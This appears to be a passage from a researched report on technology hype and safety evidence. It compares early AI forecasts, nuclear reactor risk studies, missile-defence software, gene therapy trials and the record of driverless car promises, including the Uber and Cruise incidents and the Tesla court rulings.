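The *Post* and the *Times* lean left and the *Journal* leans right, so the differences partly match the papers' politics. But the *Journal* is also a business newspaper, which may explain its interest in economic benefits equally well. Its coverage was no more favourable to hype than that of the others, and it ran several articles criticising hype.

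The figures on sources support the common suspicion that reporters who talk only to a product's makers write more favourable articles. But the subject may account for some of the difference. A report on a new product will naturally quote its makers and describe what it does, while a report on a scandal will quote other people. Some journalists also added criticism of their own. Among articles that cited only invested people, 38 per cent of those in the *Times* emphasised costs, against 7 per cent in the *Journal*.

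These results are good evidence against the belief that the press always amplifies hype. They cannot show how the press behaved in September 2026, because the sample ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sample also came from a quiet period, when coverage of AI in the three papers had declined from its 2019 peak and had not yet surged, as it did in 2023. Vicsek and colleagues recommend that future studies include "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's capability with an emphasis on catastrophe. Coding the coverage of Coxon's resignation in the same way would show how often reporters asked him or Hubinger for evidence.

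## What do earlier technologies show about promises and safety evidence?

Nobody can yet check most of what people promise or fear about AI. For some older technologies the outcomes are known, and archives show what evidence people accepted before then. Early AI, nuclear power, missile defence and gene therapy all attracted big promises and well-informed objections, but the objections had very different effects.

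### Early AI and its winters

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. He had some grounds for confidence, because a program he had written with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of a famous logic textbook. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation.

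The evidence came mostly from demonstrations in miniature worlds, such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks. These successes did not carry over to larger problems because of the *combinatorial explosion*. If a program has 10 options at every step, it must examine 100,000 sequences to look 5 steps ahead and 10 billion to look 10 steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster could look only 3 steps further in the same time.

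Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the Council published his survey with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He found respectable progress in automation and in computer models of the brain, but much less in general-purpose robots. Programs worked well only when their makers had built in a lot of knowledge about the particular problem. He also held AI to the standard of ordinary engineering. A British firm had built an automatic aircraft landing system by conventional methods, and the regulator had certified it only after the firm made a convincing case that the system would fail less than once in 10 million landings.

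Lighthill noticed that the predictions continued despite the disappointments. In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him that machines might have an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and surpass people by 2000.

John McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill had overlooked the field's main purpose, which was to study problem-solving itself, whether in people or machines. He also thought the landing system was an unfair comparison because radio signals guided it to a clear runway, while a machine that had to find a dirt strip and avoid the cows on it would need AI.

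McCarthy agreed with some of the criticism, though. He complained that researchers would get a computer to do something new and then publish the result without explaining how the program worked. He also wished that people who invented general schemes for intelligence would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He himself lost a £250 bet that a computer would play much better chess by 1978.

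Lighthill judged the AI methods of the 1970s correctly and was largely right about that decade. He was too pessimistic when he called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", since banks were using neural networks to read cheques by the 1990s. The computer chess champion that Simon predicted arrived in 1997, thirty years late. Both men judged the future of AI by the methods they knew.

Accounts still differ on how much damage the disappointment did. An overview in the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. But *Artificial intelligence: a "promising technology"* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2023) found that the criticism hardly affected West Germany, where researchers held their first organised AI meeting in 1975. The historian Thomas Haigh has argued that even the United States had no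 real first AI winter, because the professional community kept growing through the 1970s.

The next boom came from *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan announced an ambitious computing programme in 1982, and other governments feared falling behind. Hirsch-Kreinsen describes how German businesses adopted expert systems very slowly. By the end of the decade, companies were cutting their AI research sharply, and several institutes were at risk of closing. Yet the boom left Germany with a research structure that one German scientist called unequalled in Europe, and work on neural networks revived there during the 1990s.

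Galanos suggests that hype about AI moves from one social group to another instead of dying away. This fits the German case, where businesses lost interest while academics carried on. "Winter" fairly describes what happened to some budgets and companies but exaggerates what happened to the field.

The cuts also led to better evidence. When the US Defense Department returned to funding speech recognition in the mid-1980s, it made research groups run their programs on the same previously unseen recordings and had a government laboratory score the results. A group could no longer win support just by showing its program's best performance.

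### Nuclear power and accidents too rare to count

Nuclear engineers could not learn about meltdowns through repeated failure, as chess programmers can from lost games, because meltdowns could hurt people. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, published a study of what a major accident might do. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. The Commission polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor each year, but it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

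Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and strongly supported nuclear power, explained the difficulty in 1972. If the experts were right, 100 reactors would have one such accident every 10,000 years on average, so nobody could measure the rate by waiting. A clean record does not help much either. To be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of an accident is below *p*, engineers need *n* reactor-years without one, where

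(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

For a chance of one in a million, they would need about 3 million reactor-years, or 30,000 years with 100 reactors. Weinberg called such questions *trans-scientific*, meaning that they can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer them. Makers of driverless cars face a similar calculation, with miles in place of years.

The alternative was to calculate the risk, but the early attempts went badly. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes how General Electric tried in 1953 and soon ran into trouble, partly because its statisticians did not know reactors and its engineers did not know statistics. In the 1960s, one contractor estimated that a major accident might happen as often as once in 500 years of operation. Another method gave figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. General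 Electric later put the chance of a failed emergency shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Commission, complained of "fake probabilities".

In 1972 the Commission nevertheless recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a much larger study. Its leaders hoped he would bury the frightening figures from 1957. They approved the full project in May 1973, after he had given them a rough estimate that the chance of a serious meltdown was one in a million. Wellock notes that Rasmussen had hardly begun the detailed analysis at that point.

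Rasmussen's team used *fault trees*, which break a disaster down into smaller failures whose frequency engineers already know. Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps fail, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance of losing both is about one in 900. An analysis that omitted the power supply would underestimate the risk by a factor of 11.

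The 1974 draft report surprised even the team that produced it. It put the chance of a serious accident at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly 60 times the familiar figure of one in a million. Much of the danger came from small leaks, human error and faults in shared systems like the power supply, rather than from the huge pipe breaks that had worried regulators. But the team expected most accidents to do less harm than people had feared.

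The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) acknowledged that the team had "estimated, rather than measured" the risks, since American commercial reactors had never had a serious release of radioactivity. Yet it put those estimates in the same table as accident statistics. The table gave the average American's annual chance of dying in a motor accident as one in 4,000, based on a count of some 55,000 deaths, and the chance of dying in a reactor accident as one in 5 billion, based on a model.

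### What the reviewers rejected and what they kept

Critics had attacked the approach from the start. Brookhaven National Laboratory refused to calculate probabilities from so little data and lost its role in the study. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the results. After a complaint from Congressman Morris Udall, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation in 1975, asked seven experts to review the study.

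Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that the Rasmussen team's method was sound and should be used more widely. They could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error range was too narrow. Their chairman, Harold Lewis, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty". The reviewers also criticised the statistics, found the calculations almost impossible to follow, and thought the executive summary described the report poorly.

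Some defenders of nuclear power also thought Rasmussen had been too sure of his risk estimate. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the estimate was probably 12 times too high, but it also found the error range too small by a factor of 13.

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. It told its staff not to base regulatory decisions mainly on the study's probabilities, though they could still use them to compare designs. This was a sensible compromise, because a fault tree may correctly show that small leaks matter more than large ones even if errors make the total risk figure unreliable.

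Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The accident released little radioactivity, but it combined a small leak with human error, as the study had warned. Lewis and colleagues had complained months earlier that the regulator was paying too little attention to both.

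The accident supported the study's list of dangers better than its estimate of how likely a meltdown was. According to Weinberg in *Science and Its Limits*, reactors of this general type had run for only about 700 reactor-years. At the study's central estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one in that time was about 3.4 per cent. Rasmussen later said the true rate might be as high as one in 2,000, which would make the chance about 30 per cent. The accident was therefore nearly nine times as likely at the higher rate, which is useful but far from conclusive evidence for that rate.

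After the accident, regulators applied the study's insights and made more use of fault trees, and in 1995 the Commission formally endorsed this kind of risk assessment. More caution also had drawbacks. The Scientist quoted Weinberg's complaint that every unlikely accident seems more plausible once people discuss it in public, and that engineers had therefore loaded American reactors with "safety system after safety system".

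### How the calculations survived Fukushima

In the mid-1980s Weinberg proposed a test of the calculations. If the world's roughly 500 light-water reactors, the most common type, reached the year 2000 without another meltdown, people could be 95 per cent confident that the meltdown rate was below one in 3,000 reactor-years. No light-water reactor melted down in that period. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was of a different type. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three light-water reactors melted down.

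Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, asked why official risk calculations kept their authority after such accidents. He found four defences in what experts, officials and journalists said:

- The calculation did not really fail, because it never claimed that the plant could survive such a large wave. The American Nuclear Society even suggested that the plant "could actually be considered a 'success'".
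- The failure has no bearing on other plants, because this one was old, or because Japan regulated its reactors badly.
- The calculation was sound, but people broke the rules it assumed they would follow.
- The calculation was wrong, but experts have now corrected it.

Downer grants that each defence contains some truth. The Onagawa plant, for instance, was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima was and shut down safely, partly because its builders had put it on higher ground. That is good evidence that better decisions could have prevented the Fukushima accident. But people who live near a reactor need to know the chance of a meltdown from any cause, including a tsunami that the designers underestimated or an operator who hides cracks in the pipes. A calculation that leaves these causes out may be correct, but it doesn't measure that chance.

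The accident record allows a rough check of reactor safety estimates. Before 2011, according to Downer, people often quoted a figure of one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had suffered three such accidents, counting Fukushima as one. If the quoted figure were right, the chance of three or more would have been about one in 2,000. At Rasmussen's much-criticised estimate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, it would have been about 4 per cent. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since his team studied only American designs, but his estimate fits the record far better than the more reassuring one.

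The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014) contrasts a historical rate of about one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years with the French manufacturer Areva's claim that its new reactor would suffer core damage once per 1.6 million reactor-years. The historical rate does not disprove this claim, because new reactors may well be much safer than old ones. But by Weinberg's arithmetic, confirming Areva's figure would take almost 5 million reactor-years without an accident.

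### Missile defence and the test nobody could run

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was meant to shoot down thousands of Soviet missiles and warheads in flight. Within minutes, computers would have to detect them, tell them apart from decoys and assign weapons to destroy them.

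David Parnas, a leading software engineer, joined a panel advising the programme on its computing and resigned in June 1985. He objected that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, and he explained why in a series of short essays. He had worked for the US Navy for years and said he did not object to defence research.

Engineers who test a bridge with a 10-tonne lorry and a 20-tonne lorry can be fairly sure that it will hold 15 tonnes, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. They cannot be as sure about untested cases in software, because a single wrong digit can change everything a program does. They also cannot test every case. A program that depends on only 40 yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take 35 years to test at a thousand a second.

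Programmers normally release software, watch it fail and repair it. Parnas pointed out that this would not work for a missile shield, because the Soviet Union would not reveal its decoys in advance or launch a full attack as a test, and a nuclear battle would be over before anyone could fix a bug. Guidance engineers had faced a milder version of this problem when they could not test-fire missiles over the Arctic.

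The panel Parnas had left replied that December that the software was feasible if designers kept the system loosely connected. Battle stations could work largely on their own, so one could fail without bringing down the rest, and engineers could test them separately. Others pointed to the telephone network, which was enormous and very reliable. Parnas answered that the stations would still have to share information, and that telephone engineers had millions of calls a day to learn from and no enemy trying to defeat them.

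Another reply was that even a leaky shield might deter an attack, because Soviet planners could not be sure which missiles would get through. This is a better answer, but a shield that is expected to let some warheads through does not fulfill Reagan's promise to make them obsolete.

In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with Parnas. It saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically in its first use in a real war. After the Cold War the government reduced the goal to stopping a small attack, so nobody found out whether the original shield would have worked.

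A smaller system did fail in the way Parnas had in mind. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot defence battery failed to engage it. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could not store exactly in binary, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every count. After 100 hours of continuous running, the clock was wrong by a third of a second. The incoming missile covered more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. The designers had not expected anyone to run a battery for so long, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

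A one-hour test would have missed the Patriot fault, which shows why realistic test conditions matter. The failure does not prove that the larger shield would have failed, since people successfully use a lot of imperfect software.

### Gene therapy before and after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapists try to treat disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, often using a modified virus to carry them. The first approved American trial began in 1990 with a four-year-old girl who had an inherited immune disorder. She improved, but she was also taking a drug for the condition, so nobody could tell how much the new genes had helped. Over the next five years researchers started or planned more than a hundred trials, while companies and newspapers talked of a medical revolution.

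Harold Varmus, the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), asked the scientists Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky to lead a review of gene therapy. Their panel reported in December 1995 that no trial had definitively shown that gene therapy helped patients. It accused researchers and their sponsors of overselling their results, which led people to think the field was further along than it was. The panel recommended more basic research on how to get genes into cells, and better-designed trials, rather than abandoning gene therapy.

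The panel worried mainly that the treatments did not work, but four years later it became clear that some could kill. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. He volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania that could not have cured him. In September 1999 doctors gave him a large dose of a modified cold virus. He had a violent immune reaction and died four days later.

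The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had treated him even though his liver function was below the level the trial's rules required. They had also failed to promptly report serious side effects in earlier patients, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. The lead scientist held shares in a company that stood to profit from the research.

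When the NIH asked other researchers who used this kind of virus about their trials, they disclosed 691 serious adverse events. The NIH's rules required them to report all of these, but they had reported only 39, so the regulators had been judging safety from about 6 per cent of the reports they should have had. Not every event was due to the treatment, since many of the patients were very ill.

In March 2000 the two agencies required researchers to submit plans for monitoring their trials and began regular meetings to share safety data. The main professional society told members not to run trials in which they had a financial stake. Much of this enforced an existing written standard. The 1995 panel had been right about the hype, but regulators didn't check whether researchers were following the rules until a death prompted them to.

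In gene therapy's first clear success, French doctors gave working immune systems to babies born without them, but the field suffered another setback when some of the children developed leukaemia. Brown observed that only months after officials had suspended trials because of these cases, the British government promised £10 million for gene therapy and suggested that treatments might be licensed within five to ten years. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, within the forecast period, although the forecast had looked like hype in 2003. The treatment cost about €1 million per patient, and its maker gave it up in 2017 for lack of demand.

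Better treatments came later. In the main trial of Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, 29 of the 31 patients with long enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The FDA approved it in December 2023.

Standards can also loosen again. In 2024 a senior FDA official overruled his own reviewers and widened the approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease, although the therapy had missed the main goal of its largest trial. The following year two teenage patients died of liver failure, and the agency restricted the therapy's use. Families of dying children may reasonably accept more risk than other people, but that doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence that a treatment works.

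### Comparing the four cases

In every case, the promoters' evidence came from easier conditions than the ones they made promises about. AI programs moved toy blocks, and reactor analysts had good data on valves but not on meltdowns. The best critics focused on this gap, and most of them did not oppose the technology. Lewis's group wanted regulators to use fault trees more, and Orkin and Motulsky's panel wanted more research. A critic who says that a promise has not yet been shown to hold can be right even if the technology later succeeds, as gene therapy did.

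The cases differ most in how often people could try, fail and learn. Chess programmers could do this every day. Gene therapists treated patients one at a time, so they could measure both benefits and harms, though some of the people involved suffered terribly. Reactors melted down a few times in half a century, and the missile shield would have had one real test at most. Asking for more data made sense for chess programs and gene therapy. For reactors, people had to ask instead for better calculations with realistic error ranges, and for the missile shield, Parnas thought no attainable evidence would be enough.

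The standard also changed for different reasons. AI researchers lost funding. Gene therapists came under closer supervision after Gelsinger's death. The nuclear regulator disowned its risk figure because outside experts had examined the calculation. It did so before the Three Mile Island accident, so standards can change without a disaster. In missile defence, the government lowered its goal.

In *Failed technology futures* (2000), Frank Geels and Wim Smit examined why past images of the future, many of them about transport and communications, had turned out wrong. Forecasters often assumed that a new technology would replace an old one, but the two ended up being used side by side. They treated people's habits as fixed and overlooked new activities that the technology would create. They also thought too narrowly about what an activity was for. For example, someone who expects online shopping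 to empty the high street may have forgotten that people also go there to meet friends.

Geels and Smit added that promoters exaggerate some forecasts on purpose, a problem that better forecasting methods would not fix. Their account fits well with the expert systems that businesses were slow to adopt and the gene therapy that hardly anyone bought. It explains less about Simon's chess prediction or Fukushima, where people misjudged the technical problem itself.

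Like other case studies of expectations, these four do not show how often promises fail. They appear here because they are well documented, and people document a technology thoroughly when it has caused a scandal, a disaster or a long public argument. Xenotransplantation would have been a similar choice. Geels and Smit set out to study failures, as their title indicates.

Studying failures more often than successes can greatly inflate the apparent failure rate. If 300 of 1,000 promises fail, and historians write about one in ten of the failures and one in a hundred of the successes, they will produce 30 studies of failure and 7 of success. A reader of all 37 would conclude that about 81 per cent of promises fail, when the true figure is 30 per cent. Failures can also be undercounted, because a company that quietly drops a project may leave no records. To estimate the real rate, researchers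 would have to collect promises before anyone knows the outcome and then follow every one.

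## What became of the promises about driverless cars?

Driverless cars are a good test of promises about AI because powerful people named dates for them, and most of those dates have passed. The table lists some of the best-known promises, taken mainly from company announcements and executives' statements. A *robotaxi* is a taxi meant to drive itself.

| When and who | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
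| 2000, US Congress | A third of the military's ground combat vehicles would have no crew by 2015 | The military came nowhere near this |
| Sept 2012, Sergey Brin of Google | "You can count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could experience driverless cars | In 2017 selected families in Phoenix rode with a safety driver. Driverless rides opened to the public there in October 2020 |
| March 2015, Chris Urmson of Google | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | In late 2019 only selected passengers near Phoenix could ride with nobody at the wheel |
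| Aug 2016, Ford | A mass-produced car with no steering wheel or pedals would carry paying passengers in 2021 | Ford never launched one and gave up on its robotaxi partner in 2022 |
| Oct 2016, Elon Musk of Tesla | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Nov 2017, General Motors (GM) | Its Cruise unit would run robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. GM stopped funding them in December 2024 |
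| Nov 2017, Uber | It would buy up to 24,000 Volvos for self-driving between 2019 and 2021 | Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020 |
| March 2018, Waymo (formerly Google's project) | Up to 20,000 Jaguars would join its service within about two years of 2020 | Waymo had about 4,000 cars of all models in October 2026 |
| April 2019, Musk | Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Paid rides began in June 2025 with Tesla staff on board. Texas had about 1,500 Tesla robotaxis on its register in November 2026 |
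| May 2025, Waymo | It would add over 2,000 cars to its 1,500 by the end of 2026 | It reached about 4,000 by October 2026 |
| July 2025, Musk | Tesla's service would probably reach half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed | It ran in Austin and the San Francisco area, with staff on board |

Waymo's May 2025 promise turned out best. It gave the company 20 months to do more of what it was already doing. But a short deadline doesn't guarantee success. In July 2025, Musk gave himself only five months and fell far short. The list also leaves out many obscure promises, so it doesn't show what share of all such promises failed.

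### From a desert race to an investment race

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its first race for driverless vehicles in March 2004, partly to help meet Congress's goal. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. The best one covered about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six finished a course through a mock town, where they had to deal with other cars but not pedestrians.

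Google started its project in 2009 with engineers from the leading teams, including Urmson. Other companies began to fear losing their business if Google succeeded. Travis Kalanick, who then ran Uber, told Bloomberg in 2016 that developing a driverless car was "basically existential for us". GM bought Cruise that year, and in early 2017 Ford promised $1 billion to a start-up called Argo AI. The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investments and takeovers in the field between August 2014 and June 2017. Even a company that thought the dates were unrealistic had a reason to invest, since its rivals might prove it wrong.

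### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, reported the following year that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, so it had more than 100 metres in which to stop. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

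But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her movements, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a crash was imminent and then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

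The safety operator at the wheel was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, saying staff could do the second operator's note-taking afterwards from the car's logs.

The NTSB also blamed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, which expectations had clearly influenced. When California stopped Uber's test cars in December 2016 because they lacked permits, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" and presented light regulation as a way to attract the industry.

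Press accounts go further than the NTSB. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber was aiming to start a driverless service by the end of 2018, and that managers in Arizona wanted to give the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smooth ride when he visited that April. Business Insider later quoted unnamed employees as saying that engineers had limited hard braking and swerving to make rides more comfortable before his visit.

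The NTSB did not find that Uber compromised safety to impress an executive. Suppressing false alarms makes a ride smoother, but it can also make it safer, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may get hit from behind. The claim is therefore plausible but unproven, while the evidence of poor safety management is strong.

### Smaller promises and fewer companies

After the crash, executives began to speak more cautiously. In November 2018 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that driverless cars would always have some constraints. In April 2019 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Cruise postponed its 2019 launch in July, and in September analysts at Morgan Stanley cut their estimate of Waymo's value from $175 billion to $105 billion. Musk, however, made his promise of a million robotaxis that same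 year.

Some companies then gave up. Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up in which it invested $400 million as part of the deal. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

Chinese companies were short of money too. According to 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), the head of Pony.ai told his staff in 2022 that the company's first aim was to survive. Pony.ai kept going partly by hauling freight in self-driving trucks, and in 2024 robotaxis brought in less than a tenth of its revenue. Waymo could afford to wait because Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept funding it.

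### What Cruise left out

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides all over San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman there, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

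Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and published the firm's report in January 2024. According to the report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, but staff who met officials that day generally did not mention it. They planned to let officials see it in the full video, but a poor internet connection disrupted playback in some meetings. Cruise also gave reporters an account that left out the dragging, and did not correct it after learning more.

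The lawyers found that Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting false reports that their car had caused the accident. They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise was paying the lawyers, so that last conclusion calls for some caution. In November 2024 the company admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

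Cruise needed official permission and public trust to expand, so its leaders had a strong reason to care how the accident looked. The review supports that explanation, but it does not show that any particular growth target led staff to keep quiet. Keeping quiet probably did much more damage than telling the truth would have. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later, after spending more than $10 billion.

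### How many robotaxis there are now

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It has 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026), *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. State data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show that it gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September, about 50% more than a year earlier.

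The same data show some of the difficulties. Between July and September, Waymo's cars in California drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, and rides fell 3 per cent from the previous quarter. Remote staff helped the driverless cars about 4 times per 100 rides.

Tesla is growing quickly from a much smaller base. In mid-November it had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless cars, compared with Waymo's 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). A registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, while Waymo had passed 200 million by August. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not say whether its total included miles with staff supervising.

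In October, Musk declared victory over Waymo because Tesla's robotaxis had driven more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week. Lambert (2026) found in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationwide.

China has several large operators. Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres (about 240 million miles), according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. The company still had an operating loss of $68.7 million for the quarter. A third operator, WeRide, had more than 1,800 vehicles in July.

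Robotaxis are an ordinary way to get around in parts of some cities, but they are still rare overall. Waymo and Tesla robotaxis make up roughly one in 50,000 of the nearly 300 million registered vehicles in the United States.

### Courts and regulators on Tesla's claims

Tesla announced in 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware they needed to drive themselves. Nobody could check this claim until the software existed, even though it was worded as a fact about the present. Tesla also sold many customers a package called "Full Self-Driving" years before it had any robotaxis. In January 2025 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computers in some older cars whose owners had bought the package.

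California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for systems that only assist a driver. Tesla's website had described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which its cars could not do. Electrek (2026) reported that the judge in the case wrote of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

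California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and it avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling. In October 2026 it began replacing "Full Self-Driving" with "Assisted Driving" in several European countries. German officials had asked for the change and promised in return to support quick approval across the European Union, according to 24matins's *Tesla : un changement de nom pour accélérer l’arrivée de la conduite assistée* (2026).

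Customers who wanted their money back have had less success. On 16 October 2026 a US appeals court ruled that California buyers could not sue Tesla as a group, because they could not show that all of them had seen the hardware claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether the claim was false. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. Two weeks after the US ruling, a court in Seoul refused refunds to 88 owners because it found that the package had never promised a car that could drive without human involvement (Colliander, 2026, in *Domstol*).

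The Seoul and California decisions can be consistent, because a product's name can suggest more than the seller promised in the contract. A regulator can act against a misleading name, but a buyer who wants a refund may have to prove what the seller promised and that he relied on it.

The largest award against Tesla came from a fatal crash in Florida in 2019. A driver using Autopilot bent down to look for his phone, went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a couple standing beside a parked car. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the jury should not have heard Musk's past statements about self-driving. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*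 (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, lists the company's appeal as pending.

### Who turned out to be right?

Hundreds of thousands of people now ride in driverless cars every week, which is hard to reconcile with calling them hype. Some sceptics also made bad predictions. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program a computer to do, but Google's cars were driving in city traffic six years later. In October 2022 Bloomberg ran an article headlined *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*. The article was right that the industry had earned very little, but people could already hail a driverless car in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix.

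But the promoters did not keep their promises either. Google's founders were right that the technology would work, but the date they predicted was about three years too early. Musk's prediction for 2020 was off by more than five years, and his fleet is still hundreds of times smaller than he predicted. Uber, Ford and GM spent heavily and then dropped out, so an investor could have been right about driverless cars and still lost money by backing the wrong company.

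Promoters were also wrong about what the cars would replace. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025. Instead, robotaxis share the streets with private cars. Geels and Smit found that forecasters tend to overlook this kind of coexistence of old and new technologies.

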